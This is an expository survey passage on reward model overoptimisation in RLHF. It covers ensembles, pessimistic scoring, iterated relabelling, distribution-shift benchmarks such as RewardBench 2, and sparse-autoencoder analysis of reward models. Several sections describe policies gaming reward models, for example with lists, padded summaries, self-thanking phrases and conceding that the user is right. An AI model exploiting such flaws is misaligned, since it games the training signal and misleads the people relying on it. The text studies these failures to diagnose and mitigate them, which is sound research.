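Averaging five reward networks removed the false rewards in McKinney and colleagues' grid world. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried ensembles on language models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores r₁ to r₅ in three ways:

mean: (r₁ + … + r₅)/5

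worst case: the lowest of the five scores

variance penalty: mean − λ × variance of the five scores

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five give a second answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher on the worst case, 2.5 to 2. It also ranks higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 4 reduces its score to 1.

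Coste and colleagues used a gold model and reversed 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, using the ensemble's worst-case or variance-penalised score led to no overoptimisation, while using its mean score did when labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning still overoptimised the first two scores somewhat, but a small KL penalty of weight 0.01 prevented this without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

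Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models with different seeds. The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of the same 16 answers was best more than half the time. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one. Summaries selected by the largest reward models beat those of the original policy 90.0% of the time with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% with the second and 85.3% with a single model.

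Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. A language model trained for helpfulness against one of these ensembles wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers.

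Averaging reward models cannot remove an error they all share. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and the parts are independent with variance 1, a single model's error has variance 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and no number of models can bring it below 1. Penalising disagreement does not remove the shared part either, because if all five models overrate lists by 3 points, that error creates no disagreement between their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles converge on the right result when their members are unbiased, but notes that members fine-tuned from one base model may share mistakes.

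Using different model families does not reliably solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average verdict of four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems first improved, then declined while the reward continued to rise. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen proxy and one from a Llama proxy. Independent judges rated it worse than a model trained on a single proxy. Wang and colleagues tested only two proxies in two runs, so larger ensembles might still help, but the success Coste and colleagues reported evidently does not carry over to every setting.

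### Pessimistic scores

A worst-case ensemble is a form of *pessimism*, which means scoring an answer by a low estimate of its reward when the data leave the reward uncertain. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed why pessimism can be necessary. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and fit the weights by maximum likelihood, as with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. As data accumulate, the fitted weights become accurate only for combinations of features that the comparisons cover.

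Suppose one answer appears in many comparisons and has an estimated reward of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, while another appears in only two and has an estimate of 1.5 with an uncertainty of 1.4. A greedy policy picks the second answer because its estimate is higher. A pessimistic policy subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate, which gives 0.9 and 0.1, and picks the first. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons n, there are problems in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. Under the same coverage condition, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

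This is a strong argument for pessimism when the features are known. In a language model, training usually changes the features too, and nobody has a reliable measure of uncertainty for answers far from the data. An ensemble can be confidently wrong about such answers, as the lists and long summaries show. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to make its scores pessimistic. Reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model worked better without a KL penalty than with one, while reinforcement learning on the ordinary model needed the penalty. The result suggests that sufficiently pessimistic scores can replace a limit on divergence, at least within the range of optimisation the experiment covered.

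### New labels during training

Neither ensembles nor pessimism adds information about the answers that a policy has started to give. A more direct remedy is to label those answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

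R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so k rounds add βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, using a gold model to label its latest answers. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed above zero at such divergences for policies that restarted from the original language model each round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

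Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Pooling also added training data, but holding the amount constant still gave a large improvement over the first round, so the newer answers themselves probably helped. The formula treats training as one continuous process, which fits the results less well. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Restarting the policy each round was the most robust choice, though it discards what the policy had learned.

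New judgements can also enter the reward directly. Wang and colleagues checked a random share of answers during training and gave those answers their gold score instead of the proxy score. They also subtracted a penalty if the proxy had greatly overrated the answer. They made the penalty larger when checks were rarer to keep the expected penalty the same. Two judge models from another family then compared the trained language model with the original.

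| Training method | Win rate against the original language model |
|---|---|
| One proxy, no checks | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers checked, large fine | 67.2% |
| 5% checked, no fine | 68.0% |
| 5% checked, medium fine | 70.8% |
| 20% checked, small fine | 71.4% |
| Checks where two proxies disagree most | 73.1% |
| Penalty for long answers | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two proxies | 61.4% |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones, partly because a few huge fines made training unstable. The targeted checks produced the highest win rate, but they covered 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, because the proxies' scores diverged more as the policy changed. Per check, they were about as effective as random ones. Each run generated about 307,000 answers, so checking 20% of them took some 61,000 gold scores. Another model can easily supply that many, but collecting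 them from people would be a large labelling project.

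## Scoring unfamiliar prompts and answers, since 2023

Training a policy mainly changes the answers that a reward model scores. Once the model is in use, people may also write new kinds of prompts, or judge answers by a different standard from the people who labelled the training data. With a fixed test set, researchers can try to change the prompts, the answers or the standard separately, without training a policy.

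### Translated summaries

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of one reward model, a version of the language model DeBERTa, on unfamiliar prompts and answers. The model was trained on English examples to predict which of two summaries people had preferred, with the original text as the prompt and the summaries as the answers. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and compared the model's predictions with the human judgements of the English versions.

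| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers lowered accuracy more than three times as much as unfamiliar prompts did. Accuracy also fell less than expected when the prompts were completely random words, which no summary can be checked against. The model was therefore probably judging the summaries largely on their own. That would be a fault on familiar text too, so the small effect of unfamiliar prompts is probably not a sign of robustness.

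The last column concerns the model's confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring answer is the better one. A *calibrated* model is right on about 80% of the pairs for which its confidence is 80%. To measure *calibration error*, LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

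Suppose the model is 90% confident on half the pairs but right on 70% of them, and 60% confident on the other half and right on 60% of them. The calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points.

To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they altered a small share of the words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavier changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, however, if it has 50% confidence in every choice and 50% accuracy. Mild shifts are more dangerous, because accuracy falls without a matching drop in confidence. The translations had about the same effect as altering 15% of the words. The heaviest edits may also have changed which answer was right,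 since random edits can ruin the better summary, and LeVine and colleagues do not treat those results as realistic.

### A weak warning signal

A developer would like to know when a reward model is scoring something unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues adapted the *energy score*, a measure of unfamiliarity for classifiers. For two answers A and B, it is

energy = −log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A higher energy score is meant to indicate a less familiar pair. When a pair in English was compared with one whose answers had been translated, the translated pair had the higher score 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 63% when only the prompt was translated and 77% when both the prompt and the answers were. A threshold that accepted 95% of the English pairs as familiar would also have accepted about 71% of the pairs with translated answers.

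The energy formula suits a classifier better than a reward model. A classifier's score for "cat" rises as a picture looks more like the cats in its training data, so low scores for every class suggest an unfamiliar picture. A reward model's score is supposed to rise with quality. Two good summaries with scores of 2 and 1 have an energy of −2.3, and two bad ones with scores of −1 and −2 have an energy of 0.7, so the bad summaries look less familiar even if the training data contain many like them. The energy also depends on the overall level of the scores, which a loss based on comparisons leaves undetermined.

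The energy score would be least useful for policy-induced shift. If a policy exploits the reward model by finding an answer that scores 8, the pair's energy is −8 or lower, which makes the answer look extremely familiar. LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score partly because it requires only the model's outputs, which may be all an outside user can see.

### A scoring head or the language model's own probabilities

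The usual reward model computes an explicit reward in its added output layer, or *head*, while direct preference optimisation leaves the reward implicit in the language model's probabilities:

explicit reward: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

implicit reward: r(x, y) = w · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

x is the prompt and y is the answer. The vector h(x, y) contains the network's final activations after it processes both, and u contains the weights of the head. π₀ and π give the answer's probability before and after training, and w is the weight of the KL penalty. Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

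Explicit and implicit reward models behave differently on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same data and tested them on other collections of comparisons. On familiar data, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

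Changing the whole data set can change the prompts, answers and judges together, so Lin and colleagues also tested changes in prompts and answers separately. To test new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same people had judged. To test new answers, they kept the prompts from a chat data set, generated answers with versions of Llama 3 and had GPT-4 judge them by the data set's original procedure. The explicit reward did better in both tests.

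### Why the exact words matter

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This ruled out one explanation for the gap, which was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers, often a harder task than recognising them. The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to two in a trillion and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged, the correct answer gets the higher reward, but the model will practically never write it.

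Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. However, it could not produce any correct routes.

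Their own explanation comes from following one step of training. To keep the mathematics simple, they hold the activations fixed and train only the last layer. After a comparison between a chosen and a rejected answer, the explicit reward of a new answer changes in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

A reworded version of the chosen answer usually has similar activations, so its reward rises too. The implicit reward also depends on the exact words. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability away from others that could replace it.

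Suppose the next word is "yes" with probability 0.5, "sure" with probability 0.4 and "no" with probability 0.1. If a training step raises the probability of "yes" in this position, the log-probability of each word v changes in proportion to

(1 if v is "yes", otherwise 0) − P(v) − P("yes") + (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²)

This is 0.42 for "yes", −0.48 for "sure" and −0.18 for "no". The synonym "sure" loses more than the opposite, "no", only because it was a more likely alternative. A rejected answer has the reverse effect, so lowering the probability of one way to disagree can raise the reward of another.

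Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers, an implicit reward model learns nothing about words outside the training comparisons. With fixed activations, training changes only the output weights of the chosen and rejected words, so the model cannot rank two unseen words and its accuracy on them is exactly 50%. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the direction that separates good from bad answers in training also separates the new ones.

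Razin and colleagues found an even more extreme result in a controlled experiment with longer answers. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, and both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, so they ranked almost all the reworded pairs backwards. The prompts and the standard for preferring an answer were the same, so only the rewording can explain the fall.

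The results were less one-sided on larger data sets. The table shows average accuracy for reward models based on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
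| Mathematics | Mathematics from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward did better with new wording, but the implicit reward was ten points more accurate when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. That test changed the prompts, the answers and the standard for judging them, from general quality to correctness. Razin and colleagues do not know why the implicit reward did better on it. Lin and colleagues mostly tested on chat and summaries, which may be why they found a consistent advantage for the explicit reward.

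The choice between explicit and implicit rewards also affects the trained policy. Lin and colleagues used each kind to label a language model's new answers over two further rounds of training. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) has pairs of answers to chat, reasoning and safety prompts, including some meant to be out-of-distribution. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, and the researchers found no overlap between the prompts and 20 common tests of language models. In five of the six domains, the reward model must score the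 one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

| Domain | What the reward model has to recognise | Score of the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Answers without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Answers that obey a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Correct solutions | 77.6 |
| Safety | When to comply with a request and when to refuse | 96.7 |
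| Focus | Answers that stay on the topic | 98.4 |
| Ties | Any of several equally correct answers | 81.2 |

A typical prompt in the Ties domain asks for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If "red" scores 9, "green" 4 and "brown" 3, the order is correct, but a policy would gain 5 points by switching from green to red and only 1 by switching from brown to green.

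The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, averages 79.5 but has the highest mathematics score, 89.8. Models typically score about 20 points lower than they do on the first RewardBench. These results date from 2025 and do not include newer general models.

A reward model's high score on unfamiliar prompts may owe more to the language model it was built on than to the comparisons it was trained on. Malik and colleagues trained reward models and found that those based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better in mathematics than those based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are known for being good at mathematics. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark can differ from the training data in its prompts, its answers and its standard for judging them, all at once. For example,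 a model trained on people's general preferences may never have had to check whether an answer avoids the letter u.

### Test cases on which reward models disagree

Developers can tune a reward model to a public test set, deliberately or not. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, choose new test cases for each pair of reward models. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models then scored all the answers, and Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For any two answers to the same prompt, the disagreement between reward models M and N is

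disagreement = |d(M) − d(N)|

where d is a reward model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. One prompt asked what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. A Skywork model gave the two answers 0.907 and 0.319, a difference of 0.588. Another reward model, ArmoRM, gave them 0.596 and 0.745, a difference of −0.149. The disagreement was therefore 0.737.

Luo and colleagues kept the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 pairs of reward models and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better answer in each. This required 450 judgements instead of the 10,000 needed to cover every possible comparison. They ranked the reward models with a Bradley–Terry model, treating each disagreement as a match between two of them. The table shows the seven reward models that also appear among the top scores in RewardBench 2.

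| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Agreement with Claude on disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |

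The leader on RewardBench 2 came last of the ten models, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of pairs. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, only one of them can agree with Claude, so average agreement has to be near 50% however good the models are. The 24.9% therefore does not mean that the model is wrong about three in four ordinary pairs.

Five runs with different prompts and answers gave nearly the same new ranking, whereas rankings from random test cases varied much more. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

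Even so, the reordering may be due more to the judging standard than to unfamiliar text. Claude's instructions asked it to consider clarity, conciseness, depth and practicality as well as accuracy. Both answers about lemmings correctly explained that mass suicide is a myth, but the Skywork model preferred the shorter one and Claude preferred the one with more background. Most of RewardBench 2 tests for definite errors, so a reward model could be good at finding errors and Claude could still side against it in many of these disputes. Rescaling can also distort which disputes are selected. One extreme score compresses the rest of a model's scores, and disputes involving that model then depend mostly on the other model's strong preferences.

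Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of the disputed cases raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8 to 59.9. Scores rose most in Ties and mathematics but fell in Focus and Safety.

### A standard that varies between users

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the standard for judging answers. They took real users' questions about art, lifestyle and society, along with criteria for what each user wanted to know. A language model wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. For fit with the user's criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged at least 4.8, and those written to avoid them averaged about 1.5.

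The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer for 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the topic. The top model on RewardBench 2 scored 67% to 72%. But in the main test, the reward models received neither the user's history nor the criteria, so their input did not specify the standard they were supposed to apply. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between personal criteria and general quality. The raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less relevant and helpful, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of personal criteria. Reward models fine-tuned for personal preferences did no better, with accuracies between 49% and 68%.

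### From test scores to trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how useful it is in practice. They used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from one language model, on seven tests that included mathematics, code and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. Best-of-16 sampling is a fairly easy case because all the answers come from the starting policy. The reward models also varied widely in quality, so the correlation could be high even if the benchmark ranked the best few in the wrong order.

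Benchmark scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, with test averages close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation had achieved with the same data. The researchers recorded the best point of each run, so this comparison leaves out any later decline from overoptimisation.

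Some reward models with higher scores produced much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on prompts from a different source than those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training method to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a similar problem with the first RewardBench, on which higher scores among the top reward models were associated with worse policies.

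Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts the results of both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning better than earlier tests of personal preferences do. This is probably partly because they judged the resulting answers by the same kind of personal criteria that define the benchmark.

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in training only weakly, partly because the policy may rarely write answers like those in the test. RewardBench 2, for example, takes its answers from people and 20 different language models. Shang and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that errors on answers the starting policy almost never gives have hardly any effect on training. A reward model can therefore lose points on a benchmark for harmless errors, while the benchmark misses errors on answers the policy does give. However, the proof guarantees that errors on an answer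 are harmless only if the starting policy's probability of giving it is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time.

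## Sparse features inside language reward models, since 2023

A benchmark can expose an error only if it includes an answer that triggers the error. Since 2023, some researchers have instead listed the features that a reward model detects and measured how much each one adds to the score.

Many single neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Although single neurons would be simpler to list, researchers therefore looked for feature directions, as earlier work on CoinRun had done with matrix factorisation. For language models, the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder.

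### From activations to reward weights

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and the decoder adds up feature directions to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training on a large collection of texts adjusts both halves to reduce

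loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is a penalty on every active feature, which leaves only a few active on any one text. Without it, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations using directions that have no clear meaning. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If the activations lie 3 units along a single direction of length 1, the loss at feature strength z is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features.

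Training does not label the features. Researchers guess what each one detects by reading the texts on which it is most active, or they have a language model do this. Hilton's warning about labelling CoinRun directions by their strongest examples applies here too.

In the usual design, a reward model's head is linear, so the score is r = u·h, where u contains the head's weights. Putting the rebuilt activations in place of h gives

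r ≈ z₁(u·d₁) + z₂(u·d₂) + … + a constant

The dot product u·dᵢ is the *reward weight* of feature i, the number of points that one more unit of the feature adds to the score.

Take a layer with only two activations and a head u = (3, 1). Feature 1, "answers the question", has the direction (0.8, 0.6), and feature 2, "hedges", has the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Their reward weights are

3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3

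3 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = −1

An answer with feature strengths 2 and 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The activations give the same score, because the two features add up to (1, 2) at these strengths and 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Hedging has a weight of −1, so each further unit of it lowers the score by one point.

This calculation works only for features in the layer that the head reads. Later layers can combine earlier features in complicated ways, so researchers have to measure an earlier feature's effect by experiment.

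### Small language models, 2023

The first experiments examined trained policies rather than a separate reward model. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on a known reward and searched the models' activations for traces of it. In the main task, the reward came from a table of words whose sentiment people had rated from −4 to +4. A text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, within limits of ±10. A text whose only rated words were "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) would receive a reward of 1.2.

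Marks and colleagues trained two autoencoders, with different dictionary sizes, on each of the five layers whose weights had changed most. They concentrated on the features that both autoencoders found, since these are less likely to be accidents of one training run. GPT-4 then described these features. In an earlier report on the project, Marks and colleagues used this method on Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, after training it to write positive film reviews. Of 50 features, 21 had descriptions that mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 before the training. But the texts used to find the features were all film reviews, so GPT-4 may have mentioned films when describing a feature that detects negative opinions of any kind.

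In the full paper, the researchers also tried to infer the reward from the features. They compared a network's activations on sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance from the neutral sentence's activations as the strength of the implied reward, and added the plus or minus sign themselves. They trained a linear model, or *probe*, to predict this number from the features. Across three language models, the probes' predictions had rank correlations of only 0.02 to 0.09 with the true word ratings, and only the highest was statistically distinguishable from zero. For "precious", which has a true rating of 2.7, one probe predicted −0.81.

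The probes predicted the correct sign for 76% to 92% of words. This is weak evidence that the features came from the reward, because any language model needs to distinguish positive words from negative ones. Zeroing the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and had no effect in the third. These features probably played some part in earning the reward, but most of what the policies had learned must be elsewhere.

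### A preference model with 7 billion parameters, 2024

In 2024, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The model was based on the language model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They trained six autoencoders, each with 32,000 features, on six layers from layer 2 to layer 20.

To find the features that mattered most, they started with about 155,000 comparisons and kept the 2,000 with the largest difference between the two scores. For each feature they then estimated

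change in reward if feature i is removed ≈ −zᵢ × (average slope of the reward with respect to zᵢ)

If a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit lowers the reward by 0.6, removing the feature should raise the reward by 1.2. The averaging follows the same idea as the integrated gradients used in CoinRun. The researchers shortlisted the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, removed each in turn and recorded the actual change in reward. Removing all 32,000 one at a time would have taken about 100 times as much computation.

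One highly ranked feature was active on the phrase "I don't know". Removing the feature raised the reward of one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02. This increase was larger than the average gap between preferred and rejected answers, which was about 1.04 points.

The researchers then tried to exploit the features. They read the examples on which removing a feature made the most difference, guessed what it detected, and wrote short texts with and without a phrase meant to activate it. If the guess was right, adding the phrase should change the reward, and removing the feature should cancel the change. A plain "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both a statement that Paris is the capital of France and a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature closed only part of the gap. The missing full stop accounted for some of it, because punctuation also raised the score.

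Other features were easier to exploit. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. The researchers traced this to four features, which detected the thanks, the reply to it and the punctuation in between. Removing these features lowered the reward to that of the plain answer for one wording, and almost as far for another. Saying that the user was right and the assistant stood corrected could also raise an answer's reward a lot. This worked for questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Removing three features reduced this gain but did not eliminate it.

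The researchers could not exploit features active on film titles and the names of famous people. They also could not fully explain the model's low scores for web addresses, even by removing the five features that mattered most for them. Many other features seemed sensible, such as ones for good grammar and staying on topic. Since the search covered only the 2,000 most extreme comparisons, it probably missed many features that matter in ordinary ones.

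It is also unclear how much the autoencoders contributed. Without one, a developer can read high-scoring answers, notice that many contain thanks, and test the guess by adding thanks to other answers. The researchers replied that features also reveal accidental changes. Someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may delete the final punctuation without noticing, but the list of active features will show it. This is an advantage, and Reber and colleagues wanted a similar one from rewriting an answer twice, but nobody compared the two approaches on the same reward model.

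### Strange texts and ordinary ones

A more serious objection is that these texts may show only that the reward model is unreliable on unusual inputs. Assistants don't usually thank themselves in the middle of an answer, and the researchers believed the training data contained no such replies. On ordinary answers, better features may offset a crude one. For example, a penalty for including a link could be offset by a reward for the link's relevance.

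Phrase counts in the training data are consistent with this. They suggest where the model learned to penalize web addresses, but the data also includes many comparisons in which penalizing them gives the wrong answer.

Ordinary comparisons held back from training, in which only one of the two answers contains a link, could show whether a reward model relies on the link alone or weighs it against the rest of the answer. Suppose raters preferred the answer without the link in 70 of 100 such comparisons. A model that relied on the link alone would get those 70 right and the other 30 wrong. A model that weighed the link against the rest of the answer would get most of the 30 right too, and its active features should show what outweighed the link. The 2024 study did not include this test.

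Even if the objection is correct, fragility on strange inputs matters when a policy trains on the reward model. How far the policy has to move to exploit this fragility depends on the phrase. If the starting policy concedes that the user is right in 5% of its answers, a policy that always concedes this, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0, from the starting policy. That is slightly less than the divergence of best-of-64 sampling. A phrase that the starting policy almost never writes would be much harder to reach, and a KL penalty might keep the policy from learning it.

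### SARM: a head that reads features

*SAFER* (2025) used an autoencoder to identify safety-related features in an existing reward model, and tested them by using them to corrupt or clean up the preference data. That year, researchers also began to build reward models around sparse features. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), Zhang, Shi and colleagues made the features part of the reward model, SARM, which they first released in 2025.

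They began by training an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using only the activations at the last token of each sentence. They expected these activations to capture the meaning of the text so far, whereas those at individual words reflect more of the wording. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations. Next they discarded all the layers above the middle one, attached the encoder and added a linear head:

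r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

They kept the encoder fixed and used the Bradley–Terry loss to train the head and the remaining language model layers on about 80,000 comparisons. The score is therefore exactly the sum of the features' contributions, with no reconstruction error.

The sum is exact, but the names of the features are guesses. GPT-4o labeled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", yet one of its three example texts is a polite invitation to ask further questions, which has little to do with ethics. Another positive feature, "calculations and programming", is active on texts that end in a boxed mathematical answer. If it is equally active when the answer is wrong, it rewards text for looking like a calculation, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Reward training also changed the language model layers below the encoder, so they could have learned to activate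 a feature on whatever helped predict preferences, even if it didn't match the feature's original meaning.

SARM did not lose accuracy by using sparse features. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model with 7.5 billion. The benchmark's leader, which Zhang and colleagues did not include in their comparison, scored 84.1. When they replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4, which suggests that the autoencoder's training helped. An ordinary linear head on the same middle layer would be a better baseline for measuring what the sparse features added.

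### Turning up a safety feature

Because each feature has its own weight, a developer can try to change a reward model's preferences without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most strongly associated with preferred answers in the safety part of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark. They multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores rose clearly for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other answers taken together.

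Part of this result follows from the formula, since multiplying a weight w by k changes a score by (k − 1)wz, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The experiment does provide evidence that a feature chosen on one benchmark is active on the right kind of answer in another. But the group that hardly changed combined the rejected safety answers with every answer from the other domains, so a rise in the scores of rejected safety answers, which would defeat the purpose, could be hard to see. Accuracy on safety prompts before and after the change would be more informative.

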